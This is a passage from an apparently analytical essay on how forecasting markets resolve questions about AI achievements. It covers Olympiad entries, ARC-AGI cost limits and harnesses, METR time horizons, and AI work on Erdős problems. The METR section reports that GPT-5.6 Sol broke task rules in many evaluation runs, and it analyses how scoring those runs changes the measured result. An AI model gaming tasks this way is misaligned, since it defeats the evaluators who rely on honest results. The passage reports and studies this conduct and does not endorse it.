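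The Manifold market on several Olympiads resolved the same way without a deferral. Its informatics option had resolved YES by July 22, 2025, after a comment quoted the o3 paper. The criteria required an AI to "win Gold in that particular Olympiad Competition", and a strict reader could object that o3 had never entered an Olympiad.

### The live contest in 2025

OpenAI entered again in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants, under the same limits of five hours per day and 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI hadn't trained a model for the contest. It combined several general-purpose models, including the one that had scored 35 at the IMO, and used another model and a simple rule to choose which programs to submit.

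This removes the main doubts about the o3 test, because OpenAI couldn't have trained on the problems or adjusted its system to them in advance. It also means that if Metaculus had refused to count tests run after the contest, its answer would have moved by only about six months, and jack's markets with 2026 and 2027 deadlines would still have resolved YES.

The live result is weaker evidence that nobody helped during the run. The IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025) record that one company competed on site under supervision, while four took part remotely, "where the extent of human intervention could not be guaranteed". OpenAI competed in the online track, so it was presumably one of the four, though there's no sign that anyone intervened.

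The IOI's committees had foreseen this problem. In the IOI's *International Committee Minutes of the 24-28 March 2025 Meetings* (2025), the technical committee said the only fair arrangement is for companies to bring their hardware to the contest, with no outside communication. The scientific committee later said it also strongly preferred on-site entries, with the IOI monitoring the machines and enforcing limits. On-site entry would give a forecasting question a proper verifier, but it would also restrict computing to whatever a company could bring, making the test harder than the one Metaculus described.

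### A limit on submissions isn't a limit on attempts

The 50-submission rule limits only how many solutions are submitted to the judge. o3 privately made 1,024 attempts per problem. Students can also discard drafts before submitting, but they don't have time to write a thousand.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) shows how much these private attempts can matter. Its model attempted the 2025 IOI problems in rounds of 40 candidate programs and received the judge's verdicts from earlier rounds. It scored 439.28 with at most 2,000 generated programs, and could reach 507.66 with up to 5,000. The IOI's *Statistics* lists the gold cutoff as 438.30, so the model got gold by less than one point under the 2,000-program limit and might have gotten silver under a slightly lower one.

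The paper also describes a limit of 50 rounds per subtask, whereas the IOI allows 50 submissions for a whole problem. A resolver would need to find out how many programs the researchers submitted per problem before counting the score.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest, which is for university teams, handles failed attempts differently. As *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) explains, each wrong submission on a problem that a team eventually solves adds 20 minutes to its total time. A team that succeeded on its hundredth submission would get a 33-hour penalty. But the contest ranks teams first by problems solved and uses time only to break ties, so an AI could incur that penalty and still finish ahead of every team that solved fewer problems.

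## Benchmark questions that turn on budget, scaffold and scoring

When a question about an Olympiad is vague, the official rules can help settle it. Many questions about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, name only the benchmark and a score. This can leave the answer unclear, because the organizations behind benchmarks sometimes publish several scores for one model, or change the tasks or scoring after people have started forecasting. Usually nobody helps the model during the run, so the answer depends on how much the system may spend, what software surrounds it, and which runs count as successes.

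### The cost limit on ARC-AGI

The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks. In the first version, a system sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The public leaderboard had a $10,000 limit on computing costs.

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 with a small budget and a very large one. It published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and has since recalculated the costs given there.

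| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | $2,680 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | $456,000 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | $66,772 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | $760,000 |

The 75.7% score was within the limit and took first place on the leaderboard. The 87.5% score took about 172 times as much compute and far exceeded the limit.

Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* said there would be a cost restriction "roughly in line with" the $10,000 limit, but that it was unclear how to treat private models with no known price. The option for January 1, 2025 resolved NO, likely because, as a trader commented, o3 had passed 85% but at well above the permitted cost. The trader's explanation was clearly right, since the cheaper run on the public tasks scored 82.8%.

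The worry about unknown prices was also justified. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the cheaper public run originally had a listed cost of $6,677. ARC Prize's table now lists ten times that. The new figure looks like a leftover from an earlier repricing, because the other three rows match the $80 per million tokens that ARC Prize says it now uses. (Tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes.) At that price, the run's 111 million tokens would cost about $8,900. The run was therefore under the limit at its original listed cost, is over it in the current table, and is arguably under it at the $80 price. If o3 had scored 2.2 percentage points higher, traders could have disputed whether the run met the limit.

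A limit on tokens avoids this problem, though question writers can still get the numbers wrong. Manifold's *Before 2028, will any AI model achieve the same or greater benchmarks* required a model to match o3's best scores on ARC-AGI and two other benchmarks while using an average of at most a million reasoning tokens per question. o3 had used 57 million tokens per task, or about 335,000 in a lower-compute run, but the description gave the figure as 5.7 billion, which was the total for 100 tasks. Traders who trusted the description would have thought the target required a 5,700-fold reduction instead of a 57-fold one. The market resolved YES on December 27, presumably in 2025.

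ARC Prize also runs a competition with much stricter limits. The 2025 Grand Prize required 85% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, at about $2.50 per task. ARC Prize ruled out internet access, which excluded models like o3 and Claude that entrants can only reach online. A separate leaderboard lifted these restrictions. "Top score" could therefore refer to either the competition or the leaderboard, and traders in a Manifold market on ARC-AGI-2 had to work out in the comments which one applied. They concluded that it was the competition, where solutions had to be open-source and could use only $50 of computing, so a commercial laboratory's higher score wouldn't count.

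Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* kept the bar at 85% whatever the organizers did, to protect traders from rule changes. But it didn't specify which puzzles the 85% applied to, and ARC Prize moved the prize to ARC-AGI-2 that year. A later list of Manifold markets includes the same title with "(v1, 2024 dataset)" added, which is probably the same market retitled to fix the problem.

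### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 uses small turn-based games instead of grids. Nobody tells the system the rules or the goal, so it has to explore. Its score depends on how many actions it needs on each level compared with the median for people who completed that level.

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model gets all the information it needs to solve each game, but has to decide what to carry forward in its notes. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarizes the conversation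 when it gets long ("compaction").

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
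| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The scaffold mattered more than the effort setting. Astra did better and cost less on its lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than on its highest setting with the Standard harness. A question writer who set a $20,000 cost limit to keep out elaborate systems would have excluded all six runs with the simpler Standard harness and admitted four of the six with the Provider Adapter.

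ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the "apples-to-apples" figure because every model faces the same conditions. If each company supplied its own memory software, a higher score might come from the software instead of the model. ARC Prize also believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games through the minimal interface.

OpenAI had objected to this approach in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, therefore had to work out the game again and again. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as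 many output tokens.

This is a good objection, even though OpenAI benefits from higher scores. Identical conditions can still disadvantage some models more than others, and a model that has learned to rely on its earlier reasoning loses a lot when the scaffold deletes it. The two features are also general-purpose, unlike the boulder solver in the Pokémon runs. They help a model remember what it has worked out but contain no hints about the games. Still, ARC Prize's approach is better for comparing companies' models, while OpenAI's is better for finding out what its product can do. A question about unassisted completion could reasonably use either if the writer says which.

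TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that early news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from a different harness, the Standard one. The fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase, but a resolver who relied on the early coverage would have had the wrong number.

### What the ARC-AGI-3 markets left open

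The Manifold market *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* relied on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard. In April 2026, the user eapache, apparently the market's creator, realized that the rules didn't cover a scaffold built by an outsider around an existing model. Someone had just reported scoring about 80% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.6 and a fairly simple scaffold. eapache worried that counting such results would turn the market into a race to submit a scaffold for verification, and leaned towards counting only relatively "plain" language models.

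One trader replied that nobody could define scaffolding objectively, so the market should ignore it and credit whichever lab's model reached 50% first. Another wanted to resolve the market by the leaderboard, since ARC Prize had said it wouldn't test specialized scaffolds. eapache hadn't made a final decision by May 1, the date of the copy.

Astra passed 50% with the Standard harness, which seems to make the argument unnecessary. Unless another verified model passed 50% first, the answer is OpenAI under any of these readings. But if OpenAI had offered Astra only at medium effort, it would have scored 38.6% with the Standard harness and 98.4% with the memory features. eapache's proposed rule about third-party scaffolds wouldn't have settled which score counted, because the memory features came from OpenAI itself.

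Scoring rules can also change while a question is open. ARC Prize adopted a more generous method after Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* had opened. The question's creator accepted the new method because the data for the original one wasn't public. This made YES more likely without any change in the models. In June 2026, traders gave a 52% chance that a model would reach 50% before 2027. Astra's Standard score implies YES for that option.

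Astra makes Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, which stood at 16% in May, much harder to resolve. A YES requires a model to match or beat human performance "as evaluated by the creators of the benchmark", but the question doesn't mention scaffolds. Astra is clearly below the human baseline with the Standard harness. Its 99.9% score with the Provider Adapter is just below the baseline, which one trader had pointed out is "literally 100%". But ARC Prize also says that Astra surpassed the human baseline in action efficiency. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

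A model can presumably beat the average human so comfortably and still score below 100% because saving actions on one level doesn't fully make up for wasting them on another. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games, which is another possible baseline. YES seems the better reading, because the market relies on ARC Prize's evaluation and ARC Prize says that Astra passed the human baseline. But a creator who insisted on a score of 100%, or on the Standard harness, could defend NO. The market doesn't close until December 31, 2026, so a later model may settle the question more clearly.

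### METR's time horizon

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures their abilities by how long tasks take humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

To estimate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* describes how steeply success declines with length, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human *t* hours is

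1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

When *t* equals *h*, this is 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so horizons of 12 hours and 3 hours could describe the same model.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI can work on its own. AI agents typically finish the tasks several times faster than humans. The two ideas are easy to confuse, and one Manifold market described the time horizon as "a measure of AI autonomy". The tasks are mostly self-contained software work that a program can check, which makes them tidier than most jobs.

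METR makes several decisions that affect a model's result. It chooses a scaffold for each model after trying the model on a small set of practice tasks, and it limits the tokens and time per run. Software and staff then flag runs in which the model may have broken a task's rules, and human reviewers decide how to score them. Forecasters gave these reviews little attention for most models, but the reviews determined the answer for GPT-5.6 Sol.

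METR (2026) found that Sol broke the rules more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR published estimates using three ways of scoring the runs in which Sol broke the rules.

| Runs that broke the rules | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
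| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How METR counts runs that break the rules can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model tries a task six times, succeeding twice within the rules, failing once, and breaking the rules three times. Its success rate is 33% (2/6) if the rule-breaking runs count as failures, 83% (5/6) if they count as successes, and 67% (2/3) if METR ignores them. If the model broke the rules in all six runs, the rate would be 0% or 100%, or there would be no data if METR ignored them. Ignoring such runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval around the 71-hour estimate is so wide.

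No human helped Sol in any of these runs, so a question that asked only for unassisted completion would seem to allow all of them. But most people would want the system to do the task it was given, so counting the runs as failures is the sensible default. This probably understates what Sol could do, because Sol might have solved some of the same tasks within the rules. Leaving the runs out doesn't remove the bias if Sol broke the rules mostly on tasks it found hard.

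METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that Sol's software abilities weren't significantly beyond those of the best existing models. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post. It says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR is therefore a useful verifier for a forecasting question, but not a fully independent one.

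### Forecasts stated in hours

The largest estimate for Sol is at least 24 times the smallest, a gap of about 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the rate in METR's original paper, that gap represents more than two and a half years of progress. A forecaster could therefore predict AI progress almost perfectly and still be years off because METR scored the runs differently than the forecaster assumed.

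Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* shows how this could affect a resolution. The question resolves according to the highest 50% horizon among models released by the end of August, using METR's "headline" result. If Sol were the only model, the 11.3-hour estimate would put the answer in the range from 8 to 12 hours, while the other estimates would put it at 24 hours or more. The 95% interval for the 11.3-hour estimate overlaps all six answer ranges.

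Under METR's usual method, Sol probably doesn't affect the market, because Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* ranks Sol's 11.3-hour result below that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Under either alternative method, Sol alone would decide the market. The market's description allows for N/A if METR stops publishing a headline result and moves to very different tasks. METR instead used its existing tasks, published three results and endorsed none of them, which the description doesn't cover. The 11.3-hour result is the best candidate for a headline, if only because it comes from the standard method. The market closes on October 31, 2026.

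Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* has 18 thresholds, from 6 to 50 hours, and resolves each according to the longest horizon "as measured by METR". Considering Sol alone, a horizon of 11.3 hours would satisfy three thresholds, and one of 71 hours would satisfy all 18. In June, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 96% chance that METR's horizon would exceed 20 hours, although METR had warned since May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

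In an informal poll, about a dozen METR staff had given an average chance of only about 60% that a question about the time horizon at the end of 2026 would be unambiguous. Traders shared the poll in both time horizon markets, and one said a 40% chance of ambiguity "seems pretty bad".

Surveys have the same weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey of AI experts, strong forecasters and members of the public between April 20 and May 11, 2026. One item asked for the longest 80% horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median answers were 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos.

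All three groups may well have underestimated progress, but their forecasts were within half an hour of each other, so a small change in scoring could make any of them look best. An 80% horizon is particularly sensitive to scoring because it requires consistent success. If a model finishes a task in all six runs and reviewers reject two of them, its success rate on that task falls from 100% to 67%. METR gave only 50% horizons for Sol, so we can't tell from its results how far the 80% figure would have moved. The same survey asked when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours, and the experts' median answer was 2030. To score that forecast fairly, the Institute would have to decide what to do if METR again published several answers.

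METR's measure has also changed in more ordinary ways. In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, taking the total from 170 to 228. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its estimates. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* allowed for changes to the tasks by accepting a new set if it was "a clear successor" of comparable difficulty. That is better than having no rule, although someone still has to judge what is comparable.

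Other creators had to improvise resolution rules. Manifold's *Will GPT-5.1 have a longer METR time horizon than Gemini 3?* named two families of models, but METR had tested only a specialized coding version of GPT-5.1, at 2 hours 42 minutes. The creator decided to count that version, because METR might never test another, and to accept any Gemini 3 model for the comparison. An older Manifold market was about whether AI would take less than a year to go from over 50% success on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes to over 50% success on tasks of one to four hours. METR had since changed the way it reports results, so the creator converted each range to its geometric mean, giving horizons of 30 minutes and two hours. He proposed YES because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 29 minutes in October 2024 and GPT-5 had passed two hours in August 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one minute short of the first horizon,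 but a later starting date would only have shortened the time between the two. He invited objections and better methods before resolving the market.

### Resolving to the creator's credence

In the Manifold question *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, the user JacobPfau took the opposite approach and allowed "Any amount of scaffolding." This removes any argument about whether a tool was too helpful, but a system that could win might not exist simply because nobody had spent the time to build it.

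JacobPfau therefore added a fallback. If no AI had succeeded and no negative result had come out in the last quarter of 2025, the market would resolve to the probability he personally assigned to one engineer being able, in four months, to fine-tune and scaffold a pre-2026 AI that beat the community's mean Brier score over all binary questions on Metaculus. The mean Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 for YES and 0 for NO. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 80% on something that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.

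Traders then had to forecast JacobPfau's credence as well as AI progress. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 10% chance of a demonstrated win, a 20% chance of a negative result, and a 70% chance of neither. If she expects his credence to be 60% in the last case, a YES share is worth 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.52 to her, and 0.42 of that comes from the fallback. Early on, JacobPfau linked to a paper on AI forecasting and said he regretted promising not to trade. Someone, possibly JacobPfau himself, replied that they were "at 90% on this". If it was him, that remark was more useful to traders than most research on the subject.

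The market's probability was 60% in a copy from April 2025, 47% in October, and 51% on December 16, when the market was still open. The market's final resolution is unconfirmed.

One user called the market an "Excellent operationalization!" Another, who bought NO, thought the feat was possible in principle but might not happen in practice. That is the main objection to the fallback, which changes the question from what an AI has done to what an AI could do. In the Olympiad markets, van Doorn had refused to give credit for what a larger cluster might have achieved. JacobPfau gave partial credit for unbuilt software, but he had said so in the rules, so traders knew this when they bought.

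Other traders asked about unclear details. NoaNabeshima asked whether the credence covered fine-tuning, and JacobPfau said that a limited amount was fine. JacobPfau proposed requiring the AI to win on average across at least half of Metaculus' questions. A user called Bayesian asked what that meant, since the comparison would presumably be between two averages. JacobPfau agreed that his original wording had implied all questions, and the later text says "all binary questions".

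The rules still leave some important terms open. They limit the engineer's time but not the computing budget, which is odd given how much o3's ARC-AGI scores depended on compute. They don't define a negative result, so it's unclear whether a narrow defeat in a small tournament would prevent the fallback from applying. They also don't specify whether the AI may see the community prediction. If it may, it could copy the crowd's number and adjust it only when news breaks, which would take much less skill than forecasting from scratch. The creator of a similar Manifold market, *By which years will AI be shown to have a better log*, ruled when a trader asked that the AI couldn't see the community's forecast.

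Later evidence suggests that a credence around 50% or somewhat higher would have been reasonable. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, models without special scaffolds were approaching the community prediction by May 2026, and Metaculus had estimated that a good scaffold was worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. On those figures, a well-scaffolded model from December 2025 would have performed like an ordinary one from September 2026, which might have been enough to beat the community. But the estimate came from forecasting companies' systems, which a single engineer with four months might not have matched. Several people in the field thought the nine-month estimate was too low, which would make success more likely. Running the test now wouldn't settle the question, because the engineer would know about scaffolding methods developed after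 the deadline.

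## Erdős problems and the AI's share of a proof

A question about an AI solving an open mathematical problem has to specify how much of the work must be the AI's own, because such problems lack the official rules that a question writer can borrow from olympiads and benchmarks. Many of the test cases come from the thousands of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). The mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected Erdős's problems since 2023 on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In the summer of 2026, the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

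Calling an Erdős problem "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution without finding one, so a solution may already have been published. Benjamin Grayzel recounts, in a post about his own attempt at an Erdős problem, that an OpenAI researcher claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. The researcher soon backtracked, because GPT-5 had only found solutions that other people had published. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof of Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a language model. He believed it was the first time a model had solved an Erdős problem fully autonomously before any human did. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

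### Four kinds of success

Between December 2 and 9, 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) sorts Aletheia's 13 successes into four classes.

| Class | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Found the first known correct solution | 2 |
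| Partial AI solution | Found the first known solution to one part of a problem | 3 |
| Independent rediscovery | Solved a problem, but people then found an earlier solution | 3 |
| Literature identification | Found a published solution | 5 |

Mathematicians did most of the sorting. Aletheia's checks of its own answers reduced the 700 responses to 212. A first group of graders, most of them not specialists, cut these to 27, which specialists then examined with help from outside experts. Twelve of the 212 were too ambiguous to grade, and 137 were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but didn't answer what Erdős had meant to ask, usually because Aletheia had misread a technical term. That left 13, or 6.5% of the 200 the team could grade.

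"Autonomous" describes how Aletheia found a proof, but mathematicians still had to choose which proofs were worth keeping. At the Informatics Olympiad, a system lost points because it couldn't tell its good programs from its bad ones. The mathematicians also rewrote Aletheia's solutions and corrected minor errors before publication. The team fairly calls the work "semi-autonomous".

The longest step was finding out whether anyone had already solved a problem. The number of apparently new solutions had fallen from nine to five by the time of the paper. Quanta Magazine later reported four new solutions and nine old ones, so another problem has presumably been reclassified. The paper also isn't entirely consistent about Problem 281, which it lists as an autonomous resolution by another AI system but also mentions as a case in which the solution turned out to be in the literature.

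Rediscovery is especially hard to verify. Feng and colleagues read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it hadn't copied the earlier solutions, but a model can reproduce something from its training data without leaving a sign there. One of its rediscoveries, Problem 397, is a variant of a problem from China's selection test for the 2012 IMO team. A question that requires a new solution could therefore resolve YES, and that resolution could turn out to be wrong years later if someone finds an earlier solution. The question writer should say when the search for earlier solutions ends.

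Terence Tao started a broader record, a page that covers anyone's work on the Erdős problems, with any amount of AI assistance, and also tracks formal verification. Scientific American reported that, by the page's count, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025, mostly by finding old papers. A record of everyone's work needs a class for proofs that a person and an AI worked out together. The four classes of Feng and colleagues don't include one, because Aletheia worked alone until it had an answer. A forecaster could therefore cite 2, 5, 13 or about 100 AI successes from the same few months, depending on the source and the definition.

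Counts can also mislead when a problem has several versions. In May 2026, a second Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had autonomously resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) found in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements came from seven problems, of which the agent had clearly solved four. In the other three, it had settled two of three parts, proved only a variant, or relied on a particular reading of "density".

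### Problem 728 and the second request

Problem 728 is about how large the gap *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where 4!, for example, means 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. Without further conditions the problem is trivial, because if *a* = *n*, the gap is *b* and both products equal *n*! × *b*!, however large *b* is. Erdős presumably meant to exclude such cases, but the website's wording didn't make clear how.

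*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how the problem was solved. Barreto announced a proof on January 4, 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied the argument, and Harmonic's AI system Aristotle had formalized it in Lean. Users of the website decided that the proof solved only one version of the problem, called it a partial result, and agreed on which version Erdős had meant. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether it could upgrade its argument to that version. It replied that it could, and Aristotle produced the new proof on January 6.

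For a while, people thought someone had given the AI a mathematical observation for the second proof, which would have meant the proof wasn't autonomous. Barreto said this was a misunderstanding, and Tao vouched for him. Lean can't show who thought of a proof's steps, so on that point everyone relied mainly on Barreto's account.

Tao wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. He added that the solution matched the spirit of the problem, as the website's users had reconstructed it, and that nobody had found the same result in print, although similar results existed. Carl Pomerance, who had proved some of those, said within days that he could get nearly the same theorem by modifying his own earlier argument.

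In the second request, Barreto gave the model no mathematical idea but did say that its first answer wasn't good enough and what a better one should prove. A rule against any human message after the first attempt would exclude the solution, but a rule against mathematical hints would allow it. I would count the solution as unassisted, because the users were correcting the question and any solver would have needed the same correction.

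### Problem 1196 and a single prompt

In April 2026, Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. The problem concerns the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over every number *a* in the set. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured in 1966 that if all the numbers are large, this sum can't be much more than 1. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, had proved the best limit to date, about 1.399.

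Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Price got a proof of the conjecture from a single prompt. He has no advanced training in mathematics and didn't know the problem's history. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) attributes the first proof to "an autonomous run" and links to the transcript. Its eight authors include Price, Lichtman and Tao.

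Their version of the method starts from a large number and repeatedly divides it by a randomly chosen power of a prime. From 12, for instance, the chain moves to 6 or to 3 with probability log 2/log 12 (about 28%) each, and to 4 with probability log 3/log 12 (about 44%). Each number in the chain divides the one before it, so the chain can include at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of hitting each of the set's members therefore add up to at most 1. Comparing these chances with the terms 1/(*a* log *a*) gives the limit that Erdős and his colleagues had guessed.

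In hindsight, much of the earlier work amounted to always removing the largest prime factor. Tao told Scientific American that the people who had studied the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". This proof is much better evidence of an original idea than the proof of Problem 728, although it relies on a formula that was well known in related areas.

| Human contribution | Problem 728 | Problem 1196 |
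|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Barreto and Price were trying batches of open problems | Price was trying open problems |
| Prompting | The pair had learned to make problems sound easier | One prompt |
| Feedback | Users identified the intended version and Barreto asked for a new proof | None reported before the first proof |
| Rewriting | Boris Alexeev simplified the proof with Aristotle, and Sothanaphan wrote it up with ChatGPT | Tao and Lichtman shortened the proof, and eight authors wrote the paper |

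Somebody has to choose the problem, and the choice gives the model no mathematical help, but it does affect how much we can infer from a success. If Price tried 100 problems and the model solved one, its success rate was 1%, and neither he nor the press had any reason to publish the other 99 transcripts. An attempt budget for a question like this should cover attempts at other problems as well as repeated attempts at the same one.

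Prompting is a little different because it can take skill. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to present the problem as easier than it was. Such a prompt is preparation, but it doesn't contain any part of a proof, and neither does an instruction to be creative or not to search the web. Price also routinely gave each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, which is a scaffold operated by hand.

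Rewriting a proof seems harmless when the original is complete. Completeness was easy to establish for Problem 728 because Lean had already accepted the proof. For Problem 1196, Lichtman said that the raw output was "actually quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. The proof is still the AI's if the expert only clarifies the prose, but any missing step the expert supplies is human work. Only someone who compares the transcript with the paper can tell which happened. Alexeev and colleagues made that comparison possible by linking to the transcript.

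Grayzel's work on Problem 659 is harder to classify. He gave Gemini 3.0 Pro a screenshot of the problem and another user's comment. Gemini immediately proposed the right construction, a square grid stretched in one direction, but offered to test it with a computer program. Grayzel told it to prove the result instead. He later noticed that the proof had skipped one of six cases, and GPT-5.2 corrected a citation that Gemini had invented. A professor then told him that the paper needed to state Bernays' theorem, which the proof relied on, and show that it applied. Gemini supplied the central idea, but Grayzel corrected it during the run by pointing out the missing case. Feng and colleagues classify this problem as a rediscovery because an earlier solution turned up in the literature.

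Grayzel thought arguments over credit mattered for attribution but were "nitpicking" when judging the models' abilities. That's fair for someone who wants to know whether AI can be useful in mathematics, but less helpful to a trader whose market contains the word "autonomously".

### The same 68 problems for every model

Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia solved had been open because they were obscure, and that the right expert could easily have solved any of them. The best AI results no longer fit that description. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem from 1946, and Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended the paper to a top journal without hesitation. But outsiders still didn't know how many problems OpenAI had tried, at what cost, or how much guidance the model had received.

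Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath Erdős in September 2026 to answer those questions. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, covering 65 problems, for their difficulty and interest. If a problem had several versions, he picked the one that best captured its spirit, so nobody would have to revise the question during an attempt. The AI must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and a separate program checks the proof.

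Every model gets the same scaffold, which includes programming tools, memory, helper agents and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. The models have no internet access and receive no human guidance. In the official run, each model gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends when the model has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours, whichever comes first.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models this way. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, in 15 and 16 hours, and the others solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or a modified scaffold. Its results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), separately tracks solutions from anyone else.

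| What the count includes | Solved |
|---|---|
| Official run | 2 of 68 |
| All of Epoch's attempts reported in the paper | 5 of 68 |
| Solutions by anyone, with or without AI, up to October 29, 2026 | 17 of 68 |

Nobody helped Astra in either of the first two rows, so the difference between 2 and 5 conjectures solved comes mainly from its attempt budget. It solved two of the extra conjectures in only one of three tries. If its chance was one in three per attempt, a single attempt would usually fail, but three would succeed at least once about 70% of the time. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or more than $44,000 per conjecture solved, compared with about $10,000 in the official run.

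Astra disproved the other extra conjecture, Problem 1, which dates from 1931, in two of four attempts. One of these was in the official run, but an accounting mistake had given it too large a budget. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time of the test, so the scaffold used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to around $550. The disproof in the official run actually cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the official score. That was the right decision under their rules, but a forecasting question that used the scaffold's recorded cost would have counted this disproof, for a total of three.

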